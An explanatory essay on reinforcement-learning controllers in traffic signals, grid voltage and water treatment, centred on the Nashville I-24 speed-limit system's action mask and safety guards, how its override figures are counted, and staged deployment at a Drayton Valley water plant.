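# Learned controllers in public infrastructure: what traffic, power and water deployments show about earning public trust

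## What learned controllers do in public infrastructure, and what it means to trust them

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and decides its settings, such as how long a traffic light stays green, what voltage a generator holds, or how much of a chemical goes into the water at a treatment plant. Engineers have usually written the rule that connects the measurements to the settings. With a learned controller, they specify what counts as a good result, and a computer finds the rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Since about 2019, a small number of highways, junctions, grids and treatment plants have begun to use learned controllers, mostly as pilots.

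The people who drive on those roads and drink that water cannot check the rule for themselves. Whether they have good reason to rely on it depends on both the rule and the arrangements around it, such as limits on what the controller may do, tests before it goes live, and people who supervise the controller and answer for what it does.

### One junction, four kinds of control

At a crossroads where a busy main road meets a side street, a signal under fixed-time control repeats one schedule, say 50 seconds of green for the main road and 20 for the side street, with a few seconds of yellow and red in between. Engineers work out the schedule from past traffic counts and often prepare several for different times of day. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, the method suits closely spaced junctions with steady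 traffic. It needs no detectors, so detector failures cannot disrupt it. But it cannot respond to unexpected traffic, so the side street still gets 20 seconds when a football crowd empties onto it.

Vehicle-actuated control adds detectors, typically wire loops in the road surface or cameras. The side street gets a green only when a detector registers a waiting car. The green lasts for at least a set minimum, so that drivers have time to react, and further cars extend it. It ends when the gap between cars exceeds a set "passage time", or when it reaches a set maximum while traffic is waiting on another approach. The maximum also stops a broken detector that constantly registers a car from holding the green indefinitely. Some of these settings come from simple formulas. If the only detector is set back from the stop line, FHWA puts the minimum green at 3 + 2n seconds, where n is the number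 of cars that fit between the detector and the line. With room for five cars, the minimum green is 13 seconds.

An actuated signal responds to individual cars using fixed settings, while an adaptive controller changes its settings as traffic changes: the length of the whole cycle, the share of it that each approach receives (the split), and the delay between one junction's green and the next one's (the offset). In the early 1970s, traffic engineers hoped it would be enough to have a computer pick the best match from a library of stored timing plans. According to a National Academies survey of adaptive systems, traffic had often changed again by the time the signals had switched plans, and the switching was itself disruptive. Engineers in Australia and Britain responded with SCATS (the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System) and SCOOT (the Split Cycle Offset Optimization Technique), which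 became the two most widely used adaptive systems.

Adaptive control can look intelligent from the kerb, but engineers wrote its rules. The traditional approach to timing includes a formula of Webster's, which Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *GuideLight*, give as

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

where C is the cycle length in seconds, L is the time that each cycle loses while traffic stops and starts, and Y measures how close the busiest lanes are to capacity. With L at 12 seconds and Y at 0.7, the cycle comes to about 77 seconds; at 0.8 it comes to 115. SCATS uses a set of simple algebraic rules with a similar drift. Its cycle time rises in steps while traffic is light, climbs steeply as traffic builds, and flattens out towards a preset maximum. An engineer who wants to know why a light stayed red can work back through the rules.

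A learned controller has a policy in place of those rules: a trained mapping from what the controller observes to the action it takes. The usual way to produce one is reinforcement learning. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, did this for a simulated crossroads. The observation is the number of vehicles in each lane and how long the current greens have lasted. The action is a choice among eight pairs of compatible movements, one of which gets the next green. The simulator then returns a reward, a number that grades the result:

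r = − Σ (d / 300)

Here d is the delay of one vehicle in seconds, and the sum runs over every vehicle at the junction. If ten cars have each lost 30 seconds, the reward is −1.

The policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each action. Training aims to maximize the discounted sum of present and future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with γ set at 0.99, so a reward a hundred decisions away still counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The policy can therefore learn to accept a small delay now if that prevents a long queue later. At the start its choices are close to random. A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward normally follows from a given situation. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, the algorithm makes that action more likely in similar situations, and if it turns out worse, less likely. A built-in limit discourages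 large changes in any one update. Kwesiga and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated hours of traffic, although the performance of the policy trained on a single traffic pattern had levelled off before the 500th hour. Engineers train in a simulator because 500 hours on a real road would mean about three weeks of traffic, much of it under poor and erratic signals.

The finished policy cut average delay by 11 to 32%, depending on the movement, against an actuated signal that the researchers had optimised for the same traffic. The results under changed traffic matter more for public use. On a very different traffic pattern, the policy trained on only one pattern did worse on the main eastbound movements than an actuated signal timed for the new conditions. A policy trained on three patterns beat the actuated signal on most movements, but drivers waited slightly longer at some left turns with only 60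 cars an hour. Nobody wrote a rule to make those drivers wait. The longer waits followed from the choice of reward, which adds up delay over all vehicles, so turns with few cars have little effect on the total.

After simulation and before deployment, a controller usually goes through an open-loop test, in which it receives live data and computes decisions that are not carried out. In closed-loop operation, the decisions reach the signs, pumps or generators, and their effects on the traffic, water or power change what the controller measures next. (Control engineers also use "open loop" in an older sense, for a controller that takes no measurements, such as a fixed-time traffic signal.) An open-loop test can expose absurd or illegal outputs at no risk to anyone, but it cannot show how drivers would react to the controller's decisions.

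### Adaptive systems and learned systems

Controllers with handwritten rules and controllers with learned ones can both change their settings as conditions change, and both are called adaptive. The review *Traffic Signal Control via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies learned control as a branch of adaptive control, and Kwesiga and colleagues call their own learned policy adaptive. The distinction matters for trust because an agency can read a handwritten rule and object to it before it goes live. The network that Kwesiga and colleagues trained for one crossroads has roughly 45,000 adjustable numbers, judging by its layer sizes, and nobody approves a network by reading those. An agency reviewing a learned policy must therefore rely mainly on testing its behaviour and setting limits on it.

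"AI" is an even looser label, since it may refer to the cameras rather than the signal control. Connecting Cambridgeshire, the county's digital programme, describes a signal pilot in which computer-vision sensors count and classify road users, and machine-learning algorithms use those counts to time the lights. A city could buy only the sensors, in which case its cameras would use AI but its signals would still follow handwritten rules.

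Most advanced control now in service is handwritten, and even that is far from universal. US DOT's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025) reports that 36% of state highway districts with traffic signals used adaptive control in a 2023 survey, as did 21% of local agencies. Among those districts, 86% had it at fewer than a quarter of their junctions. Learned signals are much rarer. Trials began in Greater Manchester in 2020, though Jiang and colleagues mistakenly wrote in 2024 that nobody had deployed a learned signal in the real world. Their explanation of the gap between research and practice is more useful. Most cities can reliably measure only traffic flow, while researchers' policies often also need queue lengths and vehicle positions. Most signal hardware runs its phases in a fixed order. The industry also expects the cycle to lengthen, or at least never shorten, as traffic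 grows, but many learned policies do not follow this pattern.

Power grids show the same division. According to *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), automatic voltage control is common in France, Italy and China and works in three conventional layers. Local regulators hold the voltage within seconds, zone controllers correct it over minutes, and an optimiser uses an explicit model of the network to reset the zones' targets at intervals of 15 minutes or more. By comparison, the practical deployment of learned control is "nascent", according to *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which was written partly by employees of the New England grid operator. *RL2Grid* (2025), which presents a benchmark built with grid operators,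 likewise concludes that existing learning methods struggle with the hard physical constraints of real networks.

### The main cases

Learned controllers also differ in authority. Some only advise, leaving a person to act. Some choose set-points (target values that lower-level equipment maintains) within limits people set. Others act directly on the road or the grid, often with safety guards, which are handwritten rules that check each output and change it if it breaks a constraint.

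The system with the best public documentation acts directly, posting legal speed limits at 67 points along Interstate 24 near Nashville (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...*). The Manchester signals, supplied by VivaCity, went live in early 2020 (Traffic Technology Today, 2020). By 2021, a single policy had controlled five junctions at once, according to the company's own account in *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* (Highways News).

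The work at Drayton Valley, Alberta, began on a small plant inside the town's drinking-water works, according to the University of Alberta's *AI pilot project aims to make water treatment greener* (2020). The controller adjusts the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so that filters can catch them. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley’s Water Operations* reports that the approach avoids costly simulation, so learned control does not require a simulator. The supplier's own description, RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, says that operators manage the limits on the dose.

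In China, Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) installed a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu province's grid company, where it computed voltage set-points for 12 generators every five minutes. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, their paper on the work, describes a closed-loop pilot on other equipment as still under way, so it is uncertain whether the prototype's set-points ever reached the generators automatically.

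| Sector | Place | Start | Learned? | Authority | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Many cities (SCATS, SCOOT) | Early 1980s | No, adaptive | Acts directly | National Academies |
| Traffic signals | Greater Manchester | Early 2020 | Yes | Acts directly, in trials | Highways News |
| Traffic signals | Cambridge | Approved December 2020 | Yes | Acts directly, in a pilot | Connecting Cambridgeshire |
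| Highway speed limits | Interstate 24, Nashville | March 2024 | Yes | Acts directly, behind safety guards | Zhang and colleagues |
| Grid voltage | Jiangsu, China | November 2019 | Yes | Computes set-points; direct control uncertain | Diao and colleagues |
| Drinking water | Drayton Valley, Canada | 2020, as a pilot plant | Yes | Chooses set-points within operators' limits | RL Core |

### Trust and trustworthiness

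An agency that installs a learned controller will naturally want people to trust it. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is the wrong aim, and that what matters in practice is "placing trust in the trustworthy, refusing it to the untrustworthy". Other people give or withhold trust, and it does them good only if they place it well. Trustworthiness is a quality of the person or institution they are judging, and they often misjudge it. Professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. Polls of public trust therefore record people's attitudes but give no evidence about who deserves trust.

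To do that, people need evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. A voltage controller can be competent and reliable, but honesty and motivation belong to the people who build, buy and run it. Philosophers similarly distinguish trust from mere reliance, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* treats as a basic question about the nature of trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of the literature concerns trust between persons, with less on trust in institutions. By that distinction, a driver relies on a traffic-signal controller and trusts, or distrusts, the agency behind it. A workable standard would count the whole arrangement as trustworthy if it is in fact reliable, competent and answerable, whatever anyone thinks of it.

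Some philosophers also ask whether a person can trust someone while monitoring them closely. The question has practical consequences in a control room, where an operator who stops watching a controller because it has never failed may trust it more fully but makes the plant less safe.

Operators and agencies have different evidence for judging a learned controller. Operators, the people on duty who can override the system, see how it behaves from shift to shift. Shi and colleagues set out to test grid operators' concerns about whether a policy can cope with errors in the network model it trained on, lines out of service, and situations absent from its training. Agencies, the public bodies or regulated utilities that own the infrastructure and answer for it, have to decide whether the new controller improves on the baseline, meaning whatever ran before or would run instead. They can demand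 test results and write contracts.

The public can do neither. In *The quest for trustworthiness*, O'Neill (2009) asks how inexpert citizens can judge experts and agencies in medicine and science. Her answer in the Gresham lecture is indirect evidence from inspection, reporting and audit, though she warns that a measure can make an institution more trustworthy without giving laypeople information they can use. The Nashville researchers published the code of their deployed algorithm, which is useful to other engineers but almost useless to commuters.

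Users of public infrastructure are in a harder position than the intelligent shopper in O'Neill's lecture, who knows little about computers but can check the specification, the brand and the guarantee, and can leave the shop. Users don't choose the controller at a junction or a waterworks, and few could find out which one is running. Nearly 160,000 people commute daily on the Nashville corridor, where a rule-based program set the speed limits until a learned policy took over in March 2024. A driver passing a sign that read 50 could not tell that the controller had changed. Drivers can ignore the sign, and Zhang and colleagues trained their policy on the assumption that only 5% would comply. But the traffic around a driver who ignores it still responds to the posted limits, and a household on the town water supply has no comparable way to refuse. Short of moving house or taking another road,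 a user who distrusts the controller can act only through the agency, a regulator, an elected council or a court.

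## How the controller's actions are limited: the Nashville speed-limit system

The Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT) posts variable speed limits along 17 miles of Interstate 24, which runs southeast from Nashville towards Murfreesboro. These are legal limits that change with the traffic and appear on electronic signs. The signs hang from 67 gantries about half a mile apart, 34 of them over the westbound lanes towards the city. They warn drivers of slow traffic ahead, so that people can brake gradually over a mile or two instead of suddenly at the back of a queue. Since 8 March 2024, a learned policy has chosen a limit for every sign every 30 seconds, which amounts to about 193,000 choices a day.

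The Vanderbilt University engineers who built the system for TDOT added handwritten rules that remove some of the policy's options before it chooses and correct some of its choices before they reach the road. Zhang and colleagues give the formulas, so a reader can work out by hand how much these rules limit the policy.

### What the policy receives and what it can choose

Each sign has its own controller, but all 67 controllers run the same trained network. Each one decides from five numbers:

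[vᵢ, oᵢ, vᵢ₊₁, oᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₋₁]

Sign numbers start at the downstream end, so sign i − 1 is the next one a driver will reach and sign i + 1 is the one the driver has just passed. Traffic speed is v, and o is occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle is in the sensor's field. The policy receives the speed and occupancy near its own sign and near the sign behind it, plus a, the limit that the sign ahead is about to show. It receives no data on traffic further away.

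The measurements come from roadside radar units, spaced roughly every 0.3 miles. They report average speeds every 30 seconds, and the system averages those over 90 seconds to reduce noise. When several units lie between two signs, the software picks one using a method described in *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023), the simulation study that preceded the deployment. If occupancy is high at all the units or low at all of them, the software uses the unit with the slowest traffic. Otherwise, it uses the unit with the highest occupancy.

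For each sign, the policy outputs a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controllers run in sequence, starting with the sign furthest downstream and moving upstream, because a warning has to spread backwards from a queue. If the sign at the back of the queue shows 30, the one behind it can show 40 and the one behind that 50. This requires each controller to have the limit from the sign ahead before it runs. The first sign in the sequence has no sign ahead of it, so the software supplies a value of 70 instead.

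The researchers trained the policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight signs, where merging traffic created a queue that later cleared. One training run took about 12.5 hours on a single computer. The reward has three parts:

r = 0.2 r₁ + 0.3 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

The first part, adaptability, is −10 whenever traffic near the sign is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30. Otherwise it is zero.

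The second part of the reward, safety, compares a sign's limit with the limit on the sign ahead. If the sign's limit is more than 10 mph higher, the policy loses 2 points for every 10 mph of difference, so it loses 6 points for a 70 followed by a 40. Some correct steps, such as a 50 followed by a 40, earn a positive reward.

The third, mobility, grows with the actual speed of traffic:

r₃ = (e^(v/70) − 1) / (e − 1)

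with v capped at 70. It runs from 0 for standing traffic to 1 at 70 mph. Because the curve steepens, traffic at 35 mph earns only 0.38.

Mobility has the largest weight, but it can add at most 0.5 to the reward for one decision. Posting the wrong limit in congestion subtracts 2 points after weighting, and a 20 mph drop between signs subtracts 1.2. The policy still sometimes broke both rules. In three-hour simulations with 34 signs, it averaged zero to two excessive drops per run, depending on the scenario, and 17 to 33 cases of a limit other than 30 mph in congestion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function cannot guarantee that a policy will avoid a given behaviour. At 193,000 decisions a day, a breach that occurred once in 10,000 decisions would happen about 19 times a day on the road.

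### The mask and the three safety guards

Four constraints apply on the road, and the software enforces them at different points.

**Maximum step-down.** Where traffic is slowing, the limit may fall by no more than 10 mph from one sign to the next. The researchers take this rule from the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the federal standard for road signs and signals. They enforce it with invalid action masking. The network gives each of the five limits a probability, and before the software selects one, the mask removes every limit for which

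a > aᵢ₋₁ + 10

The rule limits only drops in the posted speed, so drivers leaving a queue may pass a 30 sign and then a 70 sign. Penalties during training taught the policy to follow the rule most of the time, and the researchers added the mask afterward to handle the remaining cases. In the *MARVEL* simulations, the mask eliminated excessive drops, while speed variation and queue lengths stayed almost the same.

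**Speed matching.** TDOT's traffic management center, the control room for the corridor, requires posted limits to stay reasonably close to the real speed of traffic. Such limits are easy to explain to motorists, although the requirement rules out some more ambitious ways of dissolving stop-and-go waves. The guard changes the policy's choice a into a new value V:

- if a = 30, V = min(aᵢ₋₁ + 10, f(v))
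- if a = 70 and occupancy is at or above a threshold, V = f(v)
- otherwise, V = a

Here f(v) is the next multiple of 10 above the measured speed, so f(43) is 50. The software also keeps V between 30 and 70. The first line includes the step-down limit because raising a value of 30 could otherwise override the mask's restriction. The corrected value then goes to the next controller upstream as its aᵢ₋₁.

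Speed matching acts only on choices of 30 and 70 mph, where the researchers expected the largest mismatches. It does not change choices of 40, 50 or 60, even if the policy picks 60 when traffic has slowed to 20. The mask would prevent that choice only if the sign ahead showed 40 or less.

**Maximum limit.** Most of the corridor has a maximum of 70 mph, but some stretches have 65 or 55, and operators can set a lower maximum for roadworks or special events. The guard is

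V′ = min(V, V_max)

**Debounce.** A "bounce" is a sign whose limit is higher than those on both sides of it, as in 30, 60, 50. Local design rules forbid it when only one sign is involved. The guard lowers the middle sign to the higher of its two neighbours:

V″ = max(V′_d, V′_u)

where d is the sign downstream and u the sign upstream. A rise across two signs, as in 30, 60, 50, 40, is acceptable.

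The last two guards run only after every sign has been through the mask and speed matching, so the maximum-limit guard can create a large drop between neighboring signs. For example, if operators set a maximum of 50 mph at one sign for roadworks while the sign behind it shows 70, the result is a 20 mph drop that the debounce formula does not correct. Operators could avoid this by lowering the maximum at several signs in a row, but the formulas do not do this automatically.

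### One decision, step by step

Suppose traffic at one sign is moving at 43 mph, and the policy picks a limit of 30 mph for that sign. The sign ahead is about to show 40 mph. At the sign behind, traffic is moving very slowly and the limit is 30 mph.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40 + 10 = 50, so 60 and 70 are invalid | 30, 40 or 50 |
| Policy | Chooses among the three | 30 |
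| Speed matching | min(40 + 10, f(43)) = min(50, 50) | 50 |
| Maximum limit | min(50, 70) | 50 |
| Debounce | 30, 50, 40 is a bounce, so max(30, 40) | 40 |

Drivers on this stretch pass speed limits of 30, 40 and 40 mph. Without the debounce guard, the limits would be 30, 50 and 40 mph, which would encourage drivers to speed up for half a mile and then brake.

The term "safety guard" can mislead here because these rules do not always produce the lower speed. Speed matching, for example, raised the limit to 20 mph above the policy's choice. The rules keep the signs lawful, consistent and close to what drivers see around them.

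The two published accounts of the debounce guard also differ. An earlier conference paper by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) uses the lower neighbour, which would turn the 50 into a 30. On signs with the usual 70 mph maximum, the mask ensures that a bouncing sign is exactly 10 mph above the sign ahead, and the sign behind can be no higher than the one ahead. The later formula therefore copies the sign ahead, while the earlier one copies the sign behind. Either result is lawful, but an agency auditing the system would need to know which version was running.

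### What the 98% figure counts

According to the abstract of the later paper, the learned policy operates "up to 98% of the time" and the guards override it for the rest. This is the best-known figure about the guards. CPS-VO, an online network for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems, restated this as "98% effectiveness, with minimal need for intervention" in an undated anniversary notice, *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*.

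The data cover 34,032,683 decisions between 8 March and 8 September 2024. Zhang and colleagues report how often the policy's output reached the sign unchanged:

| Direction and time | All signs | Only signs with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, whole day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, peak hours | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, whole day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 84.4% | 86.5% |

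The guards overrode the remaining decisions, which were 18.7% of the westbound total and 12.6% of the eastbound total over all signs and the whole day. In six months, they changed more than five million decisions.

Most of those changes came from the maximum-limit guard, which changed 16.1% of decisions westbound and 9.6% eastbound. The researchers trained one policy for identical signs, each with a top limit of 70. Where the maximum is 55 or 65, the policy still picks 70 whenever the road is clear, and the guard lowers it every 30 seconds. The later paper reports six such signs in each direction, while the conference paper reports six westbound and four eastbound. If every westbound sign made the same number of decisions, the published shares imply that the policy's output was used unchanged only 1 or 2% of the time on the six signs with lower maximums.

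Leaving those signs out is reasonable for judging how the policy responds to traffic, since the maximum-limit guard cutting 70 to 65 on an empty road is not evidence of a bad decision. It is less reasonable for measuring how much the system needs its guards, because without that guard those signs would have shown a limit above the legal maximum for most of the day.

Averaging over the whole day also makes the policy look better than it is, because at three in the morning the right limit is nearly always 70 mph and there is nothing to correct. In eastbound peak hours, when the choice of limit matters most, the guards changed 13.5% of decisions even on the ordinary signs. Speed matching alone accounted for 11.7%.

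The figures leave out the mask because the researchers counted the policy's output after masking. If the network strongly favoured 70 and the mask forced it down to 50, they still counted 50 as the policy's own decision. The override share therefore understates how often handwritten rules determined the result. The researchers have released a dataset that records the output of each step during one morning peak, so outsiders can at least recompute the guards' corrections for that morning.

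A low override share is also weak evidence of good control. On signs with a 70 mph maximum, a policy that always picked 60 would never be overridden, because the mask would allow 60 everywhere, speed matching would leave it unchanged, and a row of identical limits contains no bounce. Yet it would show 60 to drivers approaching a standing queue. The share measures how often the policy conflicts with the guards, so how much it shows about the quality of control depends on how much the guards cover. It also counts an override that cuts a limit from 70 to 65 the same as one that raises it from 30 to 50.

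It could be more useful as a trend. A sudden rise at one sign might indicate a faulty sensor, a change in road layout or a traffic pattern unlike those in training, and it would be visible within hours. Evidence on whether the posted limits made the road safer has to come from crash records, which take months to accumulate, and from independent measurements of traffic.

### Checks outside the algorithm

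The guards are in the same program as the policy, so a programming error could affect both. The AI program sends its speed limits to SmartWay CS, the software that TDOT's traffic management center uses to run the corridor. SmartWay CS also checks that the limits violate no constraint, then posts them on the signs.

The wider AI system also has different powers over different equipment. *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (Castro and Barbour, 2025) explains that the system posts speed limits itself but can only recommend diversion routes and changes to traffic-signal timing. For the signs that open and close lanes, it relies on a technician to enter the closure. TDOT hopes eventually to let it initiate changes to ramp meters, the signals that control how quickly cars join the highway, but had not done so when the report appeared in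 July 2025. An agency can thus limit a system by task as well as by the range of values it may choose.

SmartWay CS is a useful second check against a bug in the guards or a corrupted message, but it offers much less protection against bad measurements. Suppose a radar unit reports light traffic at 65 mph when the road is at a standstill, and the policy picks 70. Speed matching uses speed and occupancy from the same radar, so it leaves the 70 in place. If the signs on either side also show 70, the final row is lawful and contains no bounce, so it passes every check even though the sign is wrong. The software fills in missing readings before the policy runs, but a plausible false reading is harder to detect than a missing one.

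Sensor quality is therefore part of the safety case. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) concludes from the project that developers should ideally begin building a model only when the field devices and data feeds are working reliably. On a 4.2-mile stretch of the corridor, 276 cameras provide a separate source of measurements by tracking individual vehicles, but the researchers used the camera data to evaluate the speed limits, not to check them before posting.

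A check is most independent when it needs none of the measurements that might be wrong. The maximum green at an actuated signal still works when a detector fails, because it depends on a clock. Similarly, the upper limit that operators set on the coagulant dose at Drayton Valley holds whatever the water-quality sensors read, and the maximum speed limit on Interstate 24 doesn't depend on traffic measurements. But fixed limits only rule out extremes. A dose within the permitted range can still be wrong for that day's water, and 70 mph can be lawful but too fast to show drivers approaching a queue.

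### Do the guards leave anything to learn?

One could object that rules this strict leave the learned policy little influence, and the formulas partly support this. If a sign shows 30, the mask leaves only 30 and 40 for the sign immediately behind it. If traffic is moving faster than 30 mph, speed matching changes a 30 into a 40, so the result is 40 whichever the policy picks. In the worked example, the policy had three options after the mask, but only 40 and 50 could remain after speed matching.

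The policy has more freedom further from the queue. If the sign ahead shows 60 or 70, the mask removes no options, and speed matching does not change the three middle values. The policy can therefore determine how far back the slowdown begins, whether a brief dip in speed lowers the limit, and when the higher limit returns.

The rule-based program that ran before it made those decisions crudely. It lowered a limit when speed, volume or occupancy crossed a threshold for a certain time, then raised the limit in steps of 10 mph at each sign further back. In simulation it responded to small fluctuations with slowdowns that traffic did not need. In the *MARVEL* comparison, Zhang and colleagues tuned its thresholds carefully and tested it against the masked policy in three scenarios. The two methods smoothed traffic about equally well, but the longest queues were shorter under the learned policy:

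| Scenario | Drivers obeying the signs | Reduction in longest queue |
|---|---|---|
| A, two bottlenecks | 5% | 14% |
| B, one bottleneck | 50% | 59% |
| C, one bottleneck | 100% | 45% |

The study's abstract gives only the best of these results. Scenario A uses the 5% compliance that the researchers assumed in training, so its 14% is probably the better guide to the real road. Queues were shortest with no speed control, but speeds then varied more than twice as much between neighbouring points on the road. The learned policy smoothed speeds about as well as the rule-based program, with less delay.

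These simulations included the mask but not the three later guards, so they cannot show how much of the advantage remained with speed matching. The field data suggest that some of it did. When congestion formed unexpectedly, the learned system responded in less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based program.

It is less clear whether that improvement requires a neural network on the road. Zhang and colleagues examined which inputs most affected the policy's choices, using five examples of each of six kinds of change. Speed and occupancy mattered most when a sign moved into or out of the lowest limit, and the limit on the sign ahead mattered more in the zone where traffic was slowing. The sample is small, but the pattern is close to rules a traffic engineer might have written.

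The later paper proposes "distilling" the policy, or deriving a simpler description of its behaviour. If a short handwritten rule could reproduce the faster response, TDOT could use learning to discover the rule and then run that rule instead of the policy. Its engineers could read and approve the rule line by line.

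## From simulation to live control: how authority was handed over in stages

A learned policy makes its worst mistakes early in training, so engineers try to train it where mistakes do no harm, then give it control of the real system in stages. The Vanderbilt team working on Nashville's speed limits had a traffic simulator. The researchers at Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000 people, had no accurate simulator of a water plant and no money to commission one, so they built a small real plant instead.

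After launch, the Nashville policy stays fixed until the engineers release a new version, while the company that grew out of the Alberta research sells a controller that keeps learning as it runs.

### A small plant inside the real one

The small plant was running inside the town's treatment works by October 2020. It took in the same river water as the works, added coagulant and drew the water through a filter membrane. A dose that doesn't suit the water clogs the membrane, so operators have to backwash it (run water through it in reverse) more often and may have to replace it sooner.

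The researchers needed data on clogged filters, so they clogged some deliberately. Adam White, one of the project's researchers, said in an interview for *Artificial intelligence provides sustainable solutions for clean drinking water in rural community* (Davidson, 2021) that safety and regulatory concerns would rule out such experiments on a real plant. Early on, the team spoke mostly about prediction. James Bell, another researcher, told the University of Alberta in 2020 that the team wanted to "get better at predicting what is coming in" from the river.

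Work on the small plant then moved to control. In a master's thesis, *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2022) trained a policy to set the coagulant dose. In all five runs of a simplified first version, the policy learned to cut the dose to zero. Liu considered this the best dose for winter, when the river runs clean under the ice.

The small plant also exposed practical problems that a simulator could easily have left out. When Liu raised the dose from zero to 10 millilitres a minute, organic carbon in the filtered water took about 30 minutes to start rising and about three hours to level off. A policy that chooses a dose every three minutes makes ten choices before it sees any effect of the first. The pump's settings were another trap. The dose in millilitres a minute, up to a ceiling of 10, was

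10 × set-point / DOSMAX

where DOSMAX looks like the name of an upper limit. With the set-point at 2, lowering DOSMAX from 10 to 4 raises the dose from 2 to 5. Anyone who lowered it as a precaution would get the opposite of what they wanted.

Success on the small plant doesn't guarantee success on the large one. The researchers had fitted many sensors that ordinary plants lack, and a policy that depends on them can't be used unchanged at a plant without them. The delay between a dose and its effect also varies with a plant's size and flow.

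### Predictions from a frozen network and a learning one

In *GVFs in the real world*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) tested whether a neural network could predict the behaviour of a water treatment plant before anyone relied on one to control it. The plant reported 480 sensor values every second. The researchers dropped those that never changed, which left 185, and gave the network the current value and a running average of each. They also gave it the plant's operating mode, such as filtering or backwashing.

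A GVF, or general value function, is a weighted sum of a sensor's future readings:

G = o₁ + γo₂ + γ²o₃ + …

Here o₁ is the next reading and o₂ is the one after it. With γ at 0.99, most of the weight falls on the next hundred readings. If membrane pressure, rescaled from 0 to 1, stays at 0.55, G is 0.55 / (1 − 0.99), or 55. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of sum for future rewards, so a network that can predict sensor readings this way is a step towards one that can choose doses.

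The algorithm can correct the network whenever a new reading arrives. Suppose the network predicts 55, the next reading is 0.60, and its new prediction is 56. The earlier prediction should have been about 0.60 + 0.99 × 56, or 56.04. It was 1.04 too low, so the algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to raise that prediction. A frozen network predicts the same way but without the adjustment.

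Janjua and colleagues trained a network on four days of data from November 2022 and tested it on the fifth. The version that was frozen after training predicted well. They then tried a longer gap, training on 1–23 November, using the next week to choose settings, and testing on 1–7 December. Readings came every ten seconds, and predictions reached about 17 minutes ahead. Both versions began the test far from the correct values for water temperature and membrane pressure. The version that kept learning moved close to the correct values and stayed there for the rest of the week, but the frozen version did not. The researchers present this comparison as plots, without an overall error figure for either version, so it is hard to say how much continued learning helped.

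The experiment covers one week and two sensors, and the researchers replayed recorded data instead of running the network live. It also compares constant learning only with no learning, although retraining the network every night might have provided much of the same benefit.

The training record was also short, and a later study suggests that this matters. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on six months of data from the same plant. They tested it on periods starting one week, one month and three months after their year of records ended, and varied the learning rate, which sets how much each new reading changes the network. In the earliest period, very low rates worked well, so the network hardly needed to change. In the later periods, the lowest rates did worse. The two studies differ in other respects,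 but the frozen network's failure in December may be partly due to its training on only 23 days of river data.

Coblin and colleagues also tried to use the plant's logs to build a substitute for the missing simulator. Their best models predicted each next reading from what had followed the three most similar moments in the logs. For membrane pressure, these models produced realistic sequences of 30,000 readings, or more than eight hours, while neural-network models tended to break down after 50 to 100 readings. But even the best models could not reproduce how conditions would shift in a particular month, which an agency would need to rehearse a controller's learning in advance. They also did not cover the effects of changing a dose, because the network in the study only made predictions.

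### Control of the town's water

By June 2025, learned control was in use at the plant that supplies the town. *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that software from RL Core was adjusting the chemicals and how often the filters were washed. Adam White and Martha White, of the same research group, had co-founded the company. Operators set the ranges, and the software ran on servers at the plant. RL Core's *Safety Guardrails* lists the kinds of limits the company uses: a range for each set-point, a maximum change per step, and limits on process measurements. Operators also get alarms and an on-off button.

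It is hard to tell from the public record what tests the controller had to pass before it moved from the small plant to the town's supply. The Nashville team published its stages of testing, but the Alberta partners' public accounts go straight from research on the small plant to results on the large one.

Those results come from organisations with an interest in the project. Alberta Municipalities, which presents the work as an example for other towns, says the results indicate that a 13% reduction in chemical use and a 15% reduction in water wasted during backwashing are possible. RL Core gives 13% as the cut in both chemical use and chemical costs on its page about the dosing controller, alongside charts comparing the controller with operators' dosing in 2025. The two cuts would be equal only if prices stayed the same. RL Core also describes the drop in the plant's response time from 12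 hours to one as a 95% improvement, but it is 92%. The backwash figure may be a rounding of the 14.6% on RL Core's home page, although the caption there also mentions EPCOR, a different customer.

Neither organisation gives measurements of water quality from before and after the change, or names an independent body that checked the quality. Alberta Municipalities states only that the system allows operators to maintain high quality. The lack of measurements and independent checks is the most important gap in the evidence, because any controller can use 13% less of a chemical, and doing so is a benefit only if the water stayed as clean and the membranes lasted as long.

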